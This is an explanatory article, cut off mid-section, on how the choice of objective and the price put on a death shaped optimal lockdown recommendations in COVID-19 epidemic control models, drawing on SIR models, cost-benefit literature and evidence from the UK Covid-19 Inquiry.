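# How the Choice of Objective Shaped Lockdown Recommendations in Epidemic Control Models, and How to Test Objectives for AI Advisers

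## Epidemic planning models and what makes a recommendation extreme

An epidemic planning model combines equations for how an infection spreads with a formula that scores how bad each possible outcome would be. A computer then searches for the policy with the lowest total score. During the COVID-19 pandemic, economists, mathematicians and control engineers used such models to work out when a government should lock down, how strictly and for how long. Many of the answers were extreme. Some amounted to the strictest lockdown available until a vaccine arrived, and others to letting the virus spread through most of the population. In several models, a slight change to a single number could switch the recommendation from one to the other.

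These recommendations are extreme partly because of how epidemics behave and partly because of the formula the modeller chose to minimise. Telling the two causes apart requires some knowledge of the equations, which are short.

### The SIR model

The simplest model in common use dates from the early twentieth century and the work of Kermack and McKendrick. It sorts a population into three groups: the susceptible (S), who can still catch the disease, the infected (I), who can pass it on, and the recovered (R), who are immune or dead. Each letter stands for a share of the population, so the three add up to one. Alamo, Reina and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Present and Future Pandemics*, a survey of epidemic modelling and control, give the standard form, here with γ for the recovery rate:

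dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The infection rate β measures how readily contact spreads the disease. The recovery rate γ is the share of infected people who stop being infectious each day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. New infections depend on the product of S and I because a susceptible person must meet an infected person to catch the disease, and the model assumes people mix at random.

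The middle equation is equivalent to dI/dt = γI(βS/γ − 1), so infections grow when βS/γ is above one and shrink when it is below. This ratio is the effective reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. At the start of the epidemic, when nearly everyone is susceptible and nobody has taken precautions, it equals β/γ, the basic reproduction number, or R₀. For the original strain of the COVID-19 virus, Alamo and colleagues report first estimates of R₀ between 2.24 and 3.58.

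As people become infected, S falls, and the effective reproduction number falls with it. Once S has dropped to 1/R₀, the population has herd immunity and the epidemic starts to shrink without any intervention. *Lockdown interventions in SIR models* (Cianfanelli, Parise and colleagues, 2021) takes a β of 0.2 a day and an infectious period of 18 days from earlier COVID-19 studies. These values give an R₀ of 3.6, infections that initially double about every five days, and herd immunity once 72% of people have caught the disease.

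The epidemic does not stop there, however. When an uncontrolled outbreak reaches the threshold, a great many people are infectious at the same moment, and they go on infecting others while the numbers decline. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share S∞ who escape infection altogether:

ln S∞ = −R₀(1 − S∞)

For an R₀ of 3.6 the solution is about 3%, so 97% of the population catches the disease, although 72% would have been enough for herd immunity. The difference, a quarter of the population, is called the overshoot. It matters for policy because a lockdown that only slows the epidemic can still save lives permanently if few people are infectious when the population reaches the herd immunity threshold. Such a lockdown avoids the overshoot, but about 72% of the population still catches the disease.

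These quantities also give exact meanings to mitigation, suppression and elimination, which public debate used loosely. *Optimal social distancing in epidemic control* (Pisaneschi, Tarani and colleagues, 2024) defines the three strategies through a further quantity, the control reproduction number, which is the number of people one case would infect if everyone were susceptible but the current restrictions were in force. Mitigation slows the spread without deliberately pushing that number below one, and the epidemic ends because immunity builds up. Suppression pushes the number below one, so infections fall while most people remain susceptible, and cases rebound when the restrictions end. Elimination goes further and ends transmission within a territory. The paper places China, New Zealand and Australia under elimination and many European countries under suppression. It describes mitigation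 as the option that the British and American governments first invoked and that Sweden kept to for a long time.

The SIR equations cannot represent elimination exactly. The infected share can shrink towards zero but never reaches it, so a fraction of one infected person can restart the epidemic months later. Pisaneschi and colleagues treat these late rebounds as artefacts and count a long period of negligible infection as elimination, reasoning that the outbreak would almost always die out in a model that included chance.

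### Adding a planner

The equations so far only describe a disease. To get a recommendation, modellers add a planner, an imagined decision-maker who picks the policy that minimises a stated objective. Every such problem has four parts. Cianfanelli and colleagues, a team of control engineers and the economist Daron Acemoglu, provide a compact example of all four.

The control is the variable the planner can change over time, here L(t), the share of the population in lockdown on day t. Lockdown replaces β with β(1 − θL)², where θ is the effectiveness of the lockdown, or roughly the share of people under orders who comply. The factor is squared because an infection requires contact between an infected person and a susceptible one, and lockdown reduces the share of both groups who are out. With full compliance, confining half the population cuts transmission to a quarter of its original level.

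The objective is the formula that the planner minimises. Cianfanelli and colleagues add up, over every day, the work lost to lockdown and the deaths multiplied by a price:

total cost = ∫ [ L + κ(γ₀ + γ₁I)I ] dt

The term in round brackets is the daily death rate among the infected. It rises with I because crowded hospitals save fewer patients. With the values they chose, about 1% of infected people die when few are ill, and about 2% when a tenth of the population is infected at once. The price κ converts deaths into lost output. In one set of runs they set it to 20 × 365, which counts each death as twenty years of one person's work. How to set such a price is much debated, and the debate usually starts from the value of a statistical life, an estimate based on what people pay for small reductions in risk.

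The horizon is the date T at which the integral stops, so anything that happens later is not counted. Limits are constraints that the planner may not break even to lower the integral, such as a maximum share of people in lockdown, or a cap on simultaneous infections so that hospitals can cope.

A limit on lockdown can rule out some policies regardless of how deaths are weighed against lost output. With an R₀ of 3.6, holding infections level at the outset takes a fully effective lockdown of 47% of the population, or 68% if only 70% of those under orders comply. At that compliance rate, a modeller who caps lockdown at 60% of the population, perhaps because essential workers have to travel, has ruled out early suppression.

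Other papers specify the same four parts differently. Maciejowski, Rowthorn and colleagues (2021), in *Cost/benefit analysis of Covid-19 pandemic suppression using an SEIR model*, add an exposed stage for people who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on. Their control is an index of policy severity from zero to 0.8. Their objective adds the cost of restrictions, the cost of illness and a price for each death, over two years without discounting. They also assume that the government has perfect foresight, which is a fairly common assumption. In open-loop control, the planner sets the whole schedule of restrictions on the first day, using a model assumed to be correct. A feedback rule instead sets today's restrictions from today's infections, so it doesn't need a forecast of the entire epidemic.

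### Three meanings of "extreme"

People who call a planner's recommendation extreme may have any of three complaints in mind, and the remedies differ.

A recommendation can be extreme in the sense that it calls for either no lockdown at all or the strictest lockdown the model permits. Economists call this a corner solution. Control engineers call a policy bang-bang if it switches between these two limits and never settles in between. A corner solution can be reasonable. Declining to lock down for the common cold is one, and so is the strictest possible lockdown against a very lethal virus when a vaccine is three weeks away. If each extra step of restriction does more good than harm, right up to the limit, then the limit is the correct answer to the problem as posed.

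An optimiser can work properly and still recommend an extreme policy because the problem was badly posed. When Pisaneschi and colleagues gave no weight to the economic and social costs of distancing, the optimal policy was maximum restriction for the full year. They rightly found this unsurprising, since there was nothing left to trade off. Any fault lies in the zero weight, not the optimiser. When a recommended policy sits at the limit of what the model allows, that limit deserves a closer look because it determines the policy. The shape of the cost terms does too, since linear costs tend to produce on-off policies whatever the disease.

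A separate complaint is that small changes in a model's inputs can abruptly change the recommended policy, which can only be seen by comparing recommendations across inputs. Maciejowski and colleagues, for example, found that raising the price assigned to a death by about 2% led the model to recommend a long full-intensity lockdown where it had recommended none. This is partly because of how epidemics behave. If suppression is abandoned halfway, the epidemic still happens after the costs of lockdown have been incurred, so compromises between suppression and mitigation can cost more than either.

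Jumps are worrying because nobody knows the price of a death, or most other inputs, to within 2%. But Cianfanelli and colleagues point out that the total cost in their model changes smoothly even where the policy does not. At the jump, the planner is therefore indifferent between the two policies, and choosing the "wrong" one adds almost nothing to the total cost as the planner measures it. That is not very reassuring if the two policies differ by hundreds of thousands of deaths and one doubts the measure. A policy can be at a corner without jumping, as with the common cold, where doubling the price of a death does not change the policy. It can also jump between two schedules that both stay well inside the limits.

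The remaining complaint is that the policy is far from what governments did. How far depends on which government is used for comparison. A recommendation to eliminate the virus would have looked radical in Stockholm in 2020 and ordinary in Wellington. The gap also does not show whether the model or the government was mistaken. Maciejowski and colleagues reviewed their own early calculations and concluded that Britain seemed to place a surprisingly high value on life. They interpreted the gap as information about the government's priorities, but it could also be evidence that the model had left out something the government cared about.

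### Where the papers came from

Optimal control of infectious disease was an established but fairly narrow subject before 2020. Pisaneschi and colleagues write that earlier work typically studied a single intervention, such as vaccination, against a single infection in a community where life otherwise went on as normal. With few exceptions, it ignored effects on society at large, such as hospitals filling up. They attribute this to the mildness of infectious disease in modern rich countries, and they call optimal control "traditionally absent" from public health preparedness.

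The assumption that life goes on as normal did not hold for COVID-19, because the main intervention was to stop much of normal life. Pisaneschi and colleagues credit economists with prompting the new wave of work, since economists were the first to include the overall economic loss from general lockdowns in the objective. Maciejowski and colleagues say they were among the first to combine an SIR model with the kind of cost-benefit analysis that economists normally do.

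In some of the economists' papers, individuals decide for themselves how careful to be, and the case for government action is that they neglect the risk they pose to others. The rest, including the paper by Maciejowski and colleagues, have no individual decisions, and government measures act directly on the infection rate. Engineers and applied mathematicians mostly did the same, and some stated modest aims. Cianfanelli and colleagues say they seek general insights into epidemic control and do not mean to suggest specific strategies for COVID-19.

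### Whether the models reached governments

A recommendation in one of these papers is the output of a minimisation, whereas ministers decided on lockdowns with mixed advice, under pressure and often late. The British record, which a public inquiry has revealed in some detail, contains little evidence that countries closed their schools because of an optimiser's output.

Epidemiological models mattered in Britain. Most of them came through SPI-M-O, the modelling group that served the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's main channel for scientific advice. Modellers used them to answer "what if" questions, such as how many people would need intensive care under a given set of measures, but the models did not include a planner. Medley (2022), who co-chaired SPI-M-O, writes in *A consensus of evidence* that SAGE supplied evidence and did not advise which policies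 the government should develop.

In 2020, the Institute for Government's *Government must integrate different forms of advice to inform coronavirus response* described economic and epidemiological modelling as "currently done separately" and suggested that the Cabinet Office might need more analysts to bring them together. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, found the same division. The remits of SAGE and SPI-M-O did not cover the economic consequences of infection or of control measures, and the government set up no equivalent body for economics. It relied mainly on the Treasury, whose chief economic adviser at the time, Clare Lombardelli, told the Inquiry that there was no estimate of the economic cost of a lockdown, in jobs or activity, or of the cost of not having one.

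Sources also disagree about why no economic SAGE existed. The Institute for Government says the Treasury vetoed suggestions for one. The Treasury says that, as far as it knows, nobody ever formally proposed it. The Independent reported that Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, said in evidence that he had tried to suggest such a group and that it held one meeting.

In a witness statement for the Treasury, Beckett (2023), who became chief economic adviser that year and worked from files and colleagues' recollections, describes a small unit of economists that began building a combined epidemic and economic model in the summer of 2020. They joined an SIR model to NiGEM, a large model of the world economy that the Treasury already used. Outside economists had believed for a while that nobody in government had used a combined model, which turned out to be too strong. The Economics Observatory's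 *How did Treasury policy makers approach the economic response to Covid 19* said so flatly, after Lombardelli remarked in a 2022 speech that the Treasury could have built economic models "all day long" and they would have been wrong.

On 18 August 2020 officials showed Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, what the model implied for several ways of managing the virus. The preliminary results suggested a possible "sweet spot" in a strategy called Advise, under which the government would recommend precautions without ordering them. Sunak's office asked for tests of the assumptions about the reproduction number, the fatality rate and immunity. Further results at the end of the month were less encouraging. Because Advise kept the effective reproduction number close to one, it carried a much greater risk of a materially worse health outcome than mandatory measures did. The unit later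 adapted the model to vaccination and sent Sunak results in December and January.

The work Beckett describes is the nearest thing to a planning model in the British documents, but officials compared a few strategies, whereas a planner would minimise a stated total cost over every possible schedule. The officials warned that the August results depended too much on assumptions to support firm conclusions. According to Beckett, the work reinforced some broad insights, including that an uncontrolled virus would do serious economic damage and that targeted restrictions would do the least harm to the economy. It could not show which measures to impose, or where.

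In September 2020, a month after the August presentation, ministers were to discuss a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to interrupt rising infections. The Chancellor's briefing suggests that the modelling carried little weight. Hallett found that it called the economic effects "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but contained no analysis of the economic effects of going without a circuit breaker, although a planner's objective compares the cost of acting with the cost of not acting. Dominic Cummings, then the Prime Minister's adviser, told the Inquiry that the Treasury never modelled the economy in different scenarios while he was there. The dated presentations that Beckett lists contradict this. His narrower complaint, that nobody carried out a full cost-benefit analysis of lockdown, agrees with Lombardelli's evidence.

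The Treasury's defence was that models combining the epidemic and the economy were too sensitive to their assumptions to guide policy. The Economics Observatory article calls this a non sequitur. It argues that the sensitivity is real, because epidemics behave differently on either side of a threshold, and that officials who reason without equations about how the virus and the economy interact are also using a model, but one nobody can inspect. It also argues that even a crude combined model would have given officials reason to avoid both the late lockdowns and Eat Out to Help Out, the scheme that subsidised restaurant meals. This is a fair reply to the Treasury, but the criticism also applies to the planning papers, because reporting a single best policy from guessed inputs hides the thresholds that make such models useful.

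All of this evidence is British, so it does not show how other governments used similar models. Cianfanelli and colleagues mention in passing that two simple feedback rules, one holding the reproduction number at a target and the other holding the number of infections steady, informed responses in the United States and Italy and at Cornell University. These rules are much simpler than an optimal schedule, since a government can follow either without stating a value for a death.

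British ministers did not state one to their modellers either, and told them little else about what they wanted. Hallett found a lack of clearly stated policy objectives and "red lines", so the advisory groups had to guess. John Edmunds, a member of the modelling group, said the group was slow to examine lockdown in detail in early March 2020 because he could not tell whether such measures were politically acceptable. In Wales, the government scientist Robert Hoyle asked at his first meeting what the strategy was, and gathered that it was essentially to reduce harm. A planner cannot minimise "harm" until someone specifies how much lost output is equivalent to one death.

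## Putting a price on deaths

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) largely from the risks people take for money. Miners and construction workers earn more than people with similar skills in safer jobs, and part of the difference is payment for danger. In an example from an essay by the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together, 10,000 of these workers would receive $10 million for one expected death. American estimates of the VSL in 2020 were close to that figure.

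The VSL applies only to small risks, so a VSL of $10 million does not mean that anyone would agree to die for that sum. It also varies from person to person. The rich pay more for safety than the poor because they have more money, so using each person's own VSL would count rich people's lives as worth more. Using one average for everybody avoids this, but treats a death at 25 and a death at 85 as the same loss.

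In *Assessing the Wellbeing Impacts of the COVID-19 Pandemic and Three Policy Types*, Adler, Bradley and colleagues set out the main alternatives. One is to divide the average VSL by the average number of years people have left, which gives a value per life-year, and then multiply that by the years each victim loses. For the United States, they give a little over $300,000 per life-year.

A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) also accounts for health. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. The price of a QALY depends heavily on who sets it. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American body that assesses treatments, suggests $100,000 to $150,000, while its British counterpart, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, uses $25,000 to $40,000. Adler and colleagues note that differences in income explain only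 part of the gap.

A social welfare function starts from wellbeing rather than money. It gives each person's whole life a wellbeing score that reflects income, health and length of life, then combines the scores. A utilitarian function adds them, but Adler and colleagues prefer one that gives more weight to improvements for people whose lives are going badly.

### The same deaths at five prices

Suppose that an epidemic will kill 1,000 Americans unless the government acts. Nine hundred of them are 80 and would otherwise live to 90. The other hundred are 45 and would otherwise live to 80. This example uses the American prices given above.

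With a single VSL of $10 million, preventing the deaths is worth $10 billion. The older victims lose a total of 9,000 life-years and the younger ones 3,500, so at $300,000 per life-year, preventing the deaths is worth $3.75 billion. If the older group's remaining years have a quality weight of 0.7 and the younger group's 0.9, the loss is 9,450 QALYs, or $1.42 billion at $150,000 per QALY.

A simple social welfare function takes the number of good years in each life, y, as a crude measure of wellbeing and maximises the sum of −1/y across people. An extra year then counts four times as much for someone whose life is half as long. Dying at 80 instead of 90 lowers the sum by 1/80 − 1/90 = 1/720, and dying at 45 instead of 80 lowers it by 1/45 − 1/80 = 7/720. One death at 45 therefore counts as much as seven at 80, compared with three and a half when counting life-years.

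Turning this into dollars requires knowing who pays for the lockdown. If the payers have lives as good as 90 years, taking the equivalent of one year from one of them costs society about 1/90². A death at 80 is as bad as 11.25 such losses, and at $300,000 a loss the thousand deaths come to $5.4 billion. If the payers are poor or ill and have lives only as good as 60 years, each loss hurts more, and preventing the same deaths justifies only $2.4 billion. (Poorer people would also give up a year for less than $300,000, which would lower the figure further.)

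| Method | One death at 80 | One death at 45 | All 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single VSL | $10 million | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Life-years | $3 million | $10.5 million | $3.75 billion |
| QALYs | $1.05 million | $4.7 million | $1.42 billion |
| Social welfare function, better-off people pay | $3.4 million | $23.6 million | $5.4 billion |
| Social welfare function, worse-off people pay | $1.5 million | $10.5 million | $2.4 billion |

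The highest total is seven times the lowest, even though the disease and the victims are the same. At $40,000 per QALY, the top British price, the total would fall to $0.38 billion.

### British and American estimates

The published estimates for COVID-19 are about as far apart. Maciejowski and colleagues report that British studies using a conventional VSL may value each prevented death at £2 million or more, while studies that count QALYs or lifetime production typically give £200,000 to £300,000. The £2 million is the Treasury's figure, and *Estimating the monetary value of the deaths prevented* (2020) explains that it refers to the death of someone of average age, for instance in a road accident. It also estimates that suppression would prevent 159,000 deaths in Britain, worth £318 billion at the Treasury's figure and £32 billion to £48 billion at the lower range.

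Scherbina (2021), in *Assessing the Optimality of a COVID Lockdown in the United States*, traced how the choice affects a recommendation. Starting from February 2021, with vaccination under way, she projected another 203,000 American deaths if the government imposed no further restrictions. She estimated the pandemic's future cost at $1.3 trillion using VSLs and $368 billion using discounted QALYs. Excluding medical bills and lost work, which both totals include, her figures imply about $6 million per death with VSLs and $1.4 million with QALYs. Her VSLs fell with age, so applying the single American average she quotes, $8.68 million, to every death would have widened the gap.

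She then extended a national lockdown week by week until the next week's benefit no longer covered its cost of about $37 billion. With VSLs, the best length was four weeks. With QALYs, it was three weeks in her results section and two in her conclusion. Cutting the price of a death by three-quarters therefore shortened the lockdown but did not remove it. The early weeks prevent so many infections that their benefit exceeds their cost at either price, and vaccination steadily reduces the value of the later ones. The policy was much less sensitive to the price than the one Maciejowski and colleagues studied, which switched with a 2% change.

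### Lockdown as the price rises

Alvarez, Argente and Lippi (2020), in *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown*, give the fullest early account of how the price of a death shapes a lockdown. Their planner chooses L, the share of susceptible and infected people to lock down, and minimises

total cost = ∫ e^(−(r+ν)t) [ wL(S + I) + (w/r + χ)φ(I)I ] dt

The first term in the square brackets is lost output, since people in lockdown produce nothing and everyone else produces w a year. It leaves out recovered people, who can go back to work once an antibody test identifies them. The second term is the number of people dying, φ(I)I, multiplied by the price of a death, w/r + χ. The factor in front gives less weight to later costs because of a 5% interest rate, r, and because a vaccine and cure may arrive first. The average wait for these is a year and a half.

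The price of a death is based on lost output. People in the model live forever unless the virus kills them, so each death destroys an endless stream of output. At 5% interest, that stream is worth 20 years of GDP per head, or about $1.3 million. The modeller can raise or lower the price with the term χ, which is zero in the baseline.

Alvarez and colleagues defend the figure of 20 in another way. They value a year of life at three times annual consumption and assume that a typical victim loses ten years, which prices a death at 30 years of consumption. They take consumption to be two-thirds of GDP, so this again gives 20. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* compares this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure, which is 240 years of consumption. The agency values each year of life twice as highly, but most of the difference comes from the age of the victims, because the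 agency assumes that they had 40 years left rather than ten.

The death rate, φ(I) = ϕ + κI, rises with infections, as it does in the model of Cianfanelli and colleagues. In the baseline, about 1% of infected people die when few people are infected, and 3% when 40% of the population is infected.

With 1% of the population infected at the start, the planner waits two weeks and then locks down quickly, covering 60% of the population after a month. The planner then eases the lockdown gradually and ends it about four months after it began. The lockdown costs 8% of a year's GDP in lost output and prevents the deaths of 0.8% of the population. Counting both lost output and the price put on deaths, the epidemic costs the equivalent of 28% of a year's GDP, compared with 38% without a lockdown.

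Almost all of this depends on the assumption that the death rate rises as hospitals fill up. When Alvarez and colleagues held the rate at 1%, the best policy was essentially no lockdown. In their model, a lockdown saves lives mainly by keeping hospitals from filling up. It also reduces the overshoot and allows more time for a cure, but with each death valued at $1.3 million, those two benefits are worth less than the lost output.

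They also varied the price while keeping the rising death rate:

| Price of a death, in years of GDP per head | In dollars | Best lockdown | Lost output, % of a year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.65 million | Lower peak, over in about 50 days | 4 |
| 20 | $1.3 million | Peak of 60%, over in about four months | 8 |
| 30 | $1.95 million | Peak of about 60%, over in just more than six months | 12 |
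| 80 | $5.2 million | At the maximum for about eight months | 32 |
| 140 | $9.1 million | At the maximum for about ten months, starting almost at once | 20 |

The last entry for lost output is puzzling, because a longer lockdown at the same severity should reduce output more, and the paper does not explain the figure. In the runs without an antibody test, lost output does rise between the two highest prices, from 50% to 54% of a year's GDP.

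Alvarez and colleagues consider the two highest prices too high for COVID-19, given the age of its victims. They may be right, but one of them, $9.1 million, is close to the usual American VSL. An official who used that price in the model would get a recommendation of ten months of maximum lockdown, whereas the paper's abstract describes a policy with 60% of people locked down after one month and 20% after three.

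Even the highest price per death does not lead to early suppression. The model caps lockdown at 70% of people and assumes it is half effective, so the strictest policy cuts transmission to (1 − 0.35)², or 42% of its normal level. With an R₀ of 3.6, each case still infects 1.5 others at the outset. Raising the price still slows the epidemic and improves the chance that the cure comes in time.

Alvarez, Argente and Lippi (2021) report a milder lockdown in the published version, *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lock-down, Testing, and Tracing*. It covers almost 50% of the population after a month and lasts a little under four months in total. Their *Online Appendix* (2020) documents several changes to the model. They solved it with a different numerical method and made the price of a death a separate parameter, so it no longer depends on the interest rate. They also added a second control,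 tracing and quarantining infected people. To keep that extension manageable, they held the death rate constant, an assumption that had removed the case for a lockdown in the April version.

Neither the published abstract nor the appendix attributes the lower peak to any of these changes, and a revised input, such as the fatality rate or the price itself, could equally be the cause. In the April abstract, the recommended strictness of the lockdown depended on the slope of the death rate and the value of a statistical life. The published abstract keeps the slope but replaces the value of a statistical life with antibody testing.

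### Separate rules for the old

The planner in that model has to treat everyone alike, although COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old. *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multigroup SIR Model* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2021) divides the population into young, middle-aged and old, each with its own rates of infection, hospitalisation and death, and lets the planner set a separate lockdown for each group. Most of the benefit comes from a stricter lockdown for the oldest.

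According to the abstract of the first version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A multi-risk SIR model with optimally targeted lockdown* (2020), the best uniform policy and the best targeted ones could each cost 24.3% of GDP, but mortality was 1.83% under the uniform policy and 0.71% under the targeted ones. The difference is 2.7 million American lives. Because this comparison holds the economic cost fixed, it does not depend on the price put on a death. Anyone who values preventing deaths should prefer the targeted policy, provided that lost GDP is the only harm a lockdown does.

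For older people that is a poor assumption. Most of them have retired, so confining them reduces GDP very little, however long it lasts. The Cato essay lists harms that GDP doesn't measure, including the effects of isolation on mental and physical health and losing the last chance to see a dying grandparent. It cites these harms to argue against lockdowns in general, but they apply most strongly to a policy that confines older people longest.

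A rough calculation shows how much these omissions could matter. The United States had about 54 million people aged 65 and over. At $1.3 million a death, saving 2.7 million lives is worth $3.5 trillion, or $65,000 per older person. If the extra confinement were worse for the average older person than losing $65,000, the targeted policy would not be worth it. It is not absurd to think that many months alone near the end of life could be that bad. At $10 million a death, the threshold rises to $500,000, and it is hard to argue that the harm of confinement outweighs the benefit of targeting.

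Fairness is harder to include in the total. Older people would also gain most from the policy, so much of the trade-off is between their own safety and seeing other people, and they may be better placed to judge it than a planner. But the young can work more freely because the old stay at home. Some people will think this places an unfair burden on one age group, while others will think it fairer than closing schools. A total of deaths and output cannot settle which view is right. In the slides for *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multi-Group SIR Model*, Acemoglu and colleagues warn that their results are "not a literal policy prescription" and are meant to show where the gains are largest.

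### Whether age should count

The argument for counting life-years is that everyone dies eventually, and most people think it is worse to die at 30 than at 90. Adler and colleagues accept this argument and think it should be taken seriously because most COVID-19 victims were old. Using a single VSL for every death leaves age out of the calculation.

QALYs face a more serious objection. If a year with a disability counts as less than a full year, then saving a disabled person scores lower than saving a healthy person of the same age. Scherbina uses QALYs but makes the same criticism. The quality weights may also come from healthy people, who are poor judges of what life with an illness is like. Adler and colleagues would keep QALYs and give extra weight to people who are worse off. This answers the objection only if the extra weight, which somebody has to choose, is large enough to offset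 the lower quality score.

Evidence on what people pay for safety does not settle how the VSL changes with age. The Cato essay reports that estimates from workers put the VSL of a 40-year-old at one to two times that of a 65-year-old. In simulations, the VSL of a 40-year-old is anywhere from two to more than ten times that of a 70-year-old. About half of the surveys find that the VSL falls with age, and the rest find that it stays level or rises. The economist James Hammitt, one of Adler's co-authors, concluded that neither the standard models nor the data give convincing evidence of how much age affects the VSL.

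A social welfare function accounts for age by evaluating whole lives. An 80-year-old victim has already had a long life, which lowers the priority of saving them, but may have lived through poorer times, which raises it. Adler and colleagues find that the worst-off people tend to be middle-aged victims, who lose decades of life.

Their main argument for the method is that the distribution of costs can change the recommendation. They compared suppression with a looser policy of repeated short lockdowns, varying the week in which each began. When lower-income groups bore a disproportionate share of the economic cost, a late start could be better than one in the middle of the period, because the lockdown did so much harm to people who were already badly off. When richer groups bore more of the cost, early suppression was best. Standard cost-benefit analysis would not show this difference, because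 it gives each dollar lost the same weight regardless of who loses it.

The value placed on a life-year mattered just as much. When a life-year was valued at three times GDP per head, suppression was better than the looser policy, though the planner could start it late. At one times GDP per head, it was best to start either policy very late, despite what Adler and colleagues call a "staggering death toll".

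Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reasonably answer some of these criticisms. The Cato essay, which is a general defence and not a reply to Adler and colleagues, points out that people trade safety against other things whenever they drive or take a dangerous job. Economists estimate a VSL from those decisions. A social welfare function needs a measure of wellbeing, for which Adler and colleagues list several competing methods. It also requires an ethical choice about how much priority to give the worse off. Economists also commonly argue that governments should redistribute through taxes and benefits and choose other policies by their total net benefit. That works if the government actually compensates the people who lose their jobs, and Adler and colleagues agree that strong social protection would improve the outcome.

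The appeal to people's own choices is weaker in a pandemic, however, because the risks are much larger than those in the wage data. In Hammitt's extrapolation, which the Cato essay uses, people would pay $990 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death but only $48,600 to avoid a risk a hundred times larger, so the essay proposes a VSL of about $5 million. This adjustment assumes that everyone faced a risk of about 1%, but the young faced far less and the very old far more. Even $48,600 may be too much, because Hammitt doubted that a household with $60,000 of wealth would spend most of it to remove a 1% risk.

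VoxEU's *UK lockdown balancing costs against benefits* argues instead that the government should apply the same limit on spending per QALY to COVID-19 as the National Health Service applies to cancer or heart disease. By that standard, the costs of continuing the British lockdown appeared to exceed the benefits. The article also recognises a case for much higher values, citing the American VSL of around $10 million.

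The consistency argument is strong when two treatments compete for one health budget, but it is weaker for a lockdown, because the limit reflects what the health service can afford and most of a lockdown's cost falls outside the health service's budget.

### Who sets the price

In most of these papers, the modellers set the price of a death themselves. Alvarez and colleagues chose 20 years of GDP and judged 80 years too high. Their reasons are sensible, but nobody had asked them to decide how much an old person's death matters. Maciejowski and colleagues were more careful. They used the Treasury's figure of £2 million in most of their examples, but they declined to treat any single value as definitive and ran the model across a range of values.

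Some researchers have used governments' policies to infer how they valued lives. *Cross-Country Comparisons of Covid-19* uses the timing of interventions in nine countries to infer the relative prices their governments put on citizens' lives. Rowthorn and Maciejowski's *A cost-benefit analysis of the COVID-19 disease* (2020) found that a ten-week British lockdown was optimal only if the life of a COVID-19 victim was worth more than £10 million, five times the Treasury's figure. But ministers may have been trying to keep hospitals open, or may have expected a lockdown to cost less than the economists did. Using a price inferred from a policy to justify that policy would also be circular.

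Elected ministers should make this decision, because it determines how much some citizens must give up so that others live longer, and neither wage data nor expertise in epidemics can settle that. Economists can tell ministers what people pay to avoid small risks, and modellers can report how the recommendation varies with the price. Adler and colleagues also see a practical reason for openness, since a long lockdown needs public cooperation and people are more likely to cooperate if the government has explained its value judgements.

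British ministers could have used existing official figures. The Treasury already had a price for preventing a death, and the health service had a limit on what it would spend to gain a QALY. Applied to COVID-19, the Treasury's figure gives about £2 million per death, while QALY-based studies give roughly a tenth of that. The choice depends on whether an 80-year-old's death from the virus should count the same as an average road death or be valued by the years of healthy life lost, and a minister can defend either answer in Parliament.

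## Why a small change in the price of a death can reverse the policy

No price for a death is exact, so a minister who adopts one needs to know how much a slightly different price would change the recommendation. In the model of Maciejowski and colleagues, the recommendation usually changes little. As the price rises from £870,000 to £2 million per death, the best policy still begins with a full lockdown of about a hundred days, and deaths over two years fall only from 41,000 to 36,000. But when they lowered the price from £870,000 to £850,000, the best policy no longer included a full lockdown, and deaths rose to 272,000.

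| Price of a death | Deaths | Economic cost per head | Lockdown at full intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| £850,000 | 272,000 | £1,857 | None |
| £870,000 | 41,000 | £4,541 | Nearly 100 days |
| £2 million | 36,000 | £4,630 | 105 days |

All three runs start in Britain in early January 2021, with almost 2% of the population infected and an R₀ of 3.75. They leave out vaccination and contact tracing. Each day of restrictions at severity q, which runs from zero to 0.8, costs every person

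£10 × (q/0.8)³

A full lockdown therefore costs £10 per head per day, while restrictions half as severe cost only £1.25. The planner skips the moderate policies, even though this formula should favour them by making the first steps cheap and the last ones expensive.

### The dent in the efficiency frontier

Suppose we plot each possible policy on a chart, with economic cost on the horizontal axis and deaths on the vertical axis. Some policies are wasteful because another policy has fewer deaths at the same cost. The rest form the efficiency frontier, where reducing deaths further would raise the economic cost. The frontier slopes down from no restrictions at the top left to two years of full lockdown at the bottom right.

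The planner minimises the economic cost plus the number of deaths times the price of a death. On the chart, outcomes with the same total lie on a straight line, and the price sets the line's slope. The planner finds the best policy by sliding this line towards the origin until it only just touches the frontier.

When a frontier curves smoothly towards the origin along its whole length, the line touches it at one point, and raising the price moves that point gradually towards fewer deaths. The frontier that Maciejowski and colleagues computed curves this way at both ends, but has a dent in the middle where it bulges away from the origin. At one particular price, the line touches both rims of the dent and nothing in between. If the price rises slightly, the line tilts and the point of contact jumps from the rim with more deaths to the rim with fewer.

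The same result follows from arithmetic. Suppose that a government tossed a coin to choose between the £850,000 and £870,000 policies in the table. It would expect 156,000 deaths and an economic cost of £3,199 a head. Now suppose that the best available compromise also leads to 156,000 deaths but costs £3,400 a head. The coin toss is better whatever the price of a death, because it has the same expected deaths and a lower economic cost. Its expected total cost is the average of the totals for the two extreme policies, so at least one of them must cost no more than the coin toss, and therefore less than the compromise. Changing the price of a death can only change which of the two extremes is better.

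Any objective that adds two quantities with fixed weights has this limitation. A modeller who optimises such an objective at hundreds of prices will find every policy outside the dent but none inside it, and could easily conclude that no compromise exists.

### Where the dent comes from

The dent arises partly because the epidemic still follows when suppression stops early. It also arises because immunity lowers the cost of restrictions, and does so at an uneven rate. To show this, we can use the inputs of Maciejowski and colleagues to calculate roughly what it would cost to hold infections level, so that each case leads to exactly one more, after different shares of the population had caught the virus.

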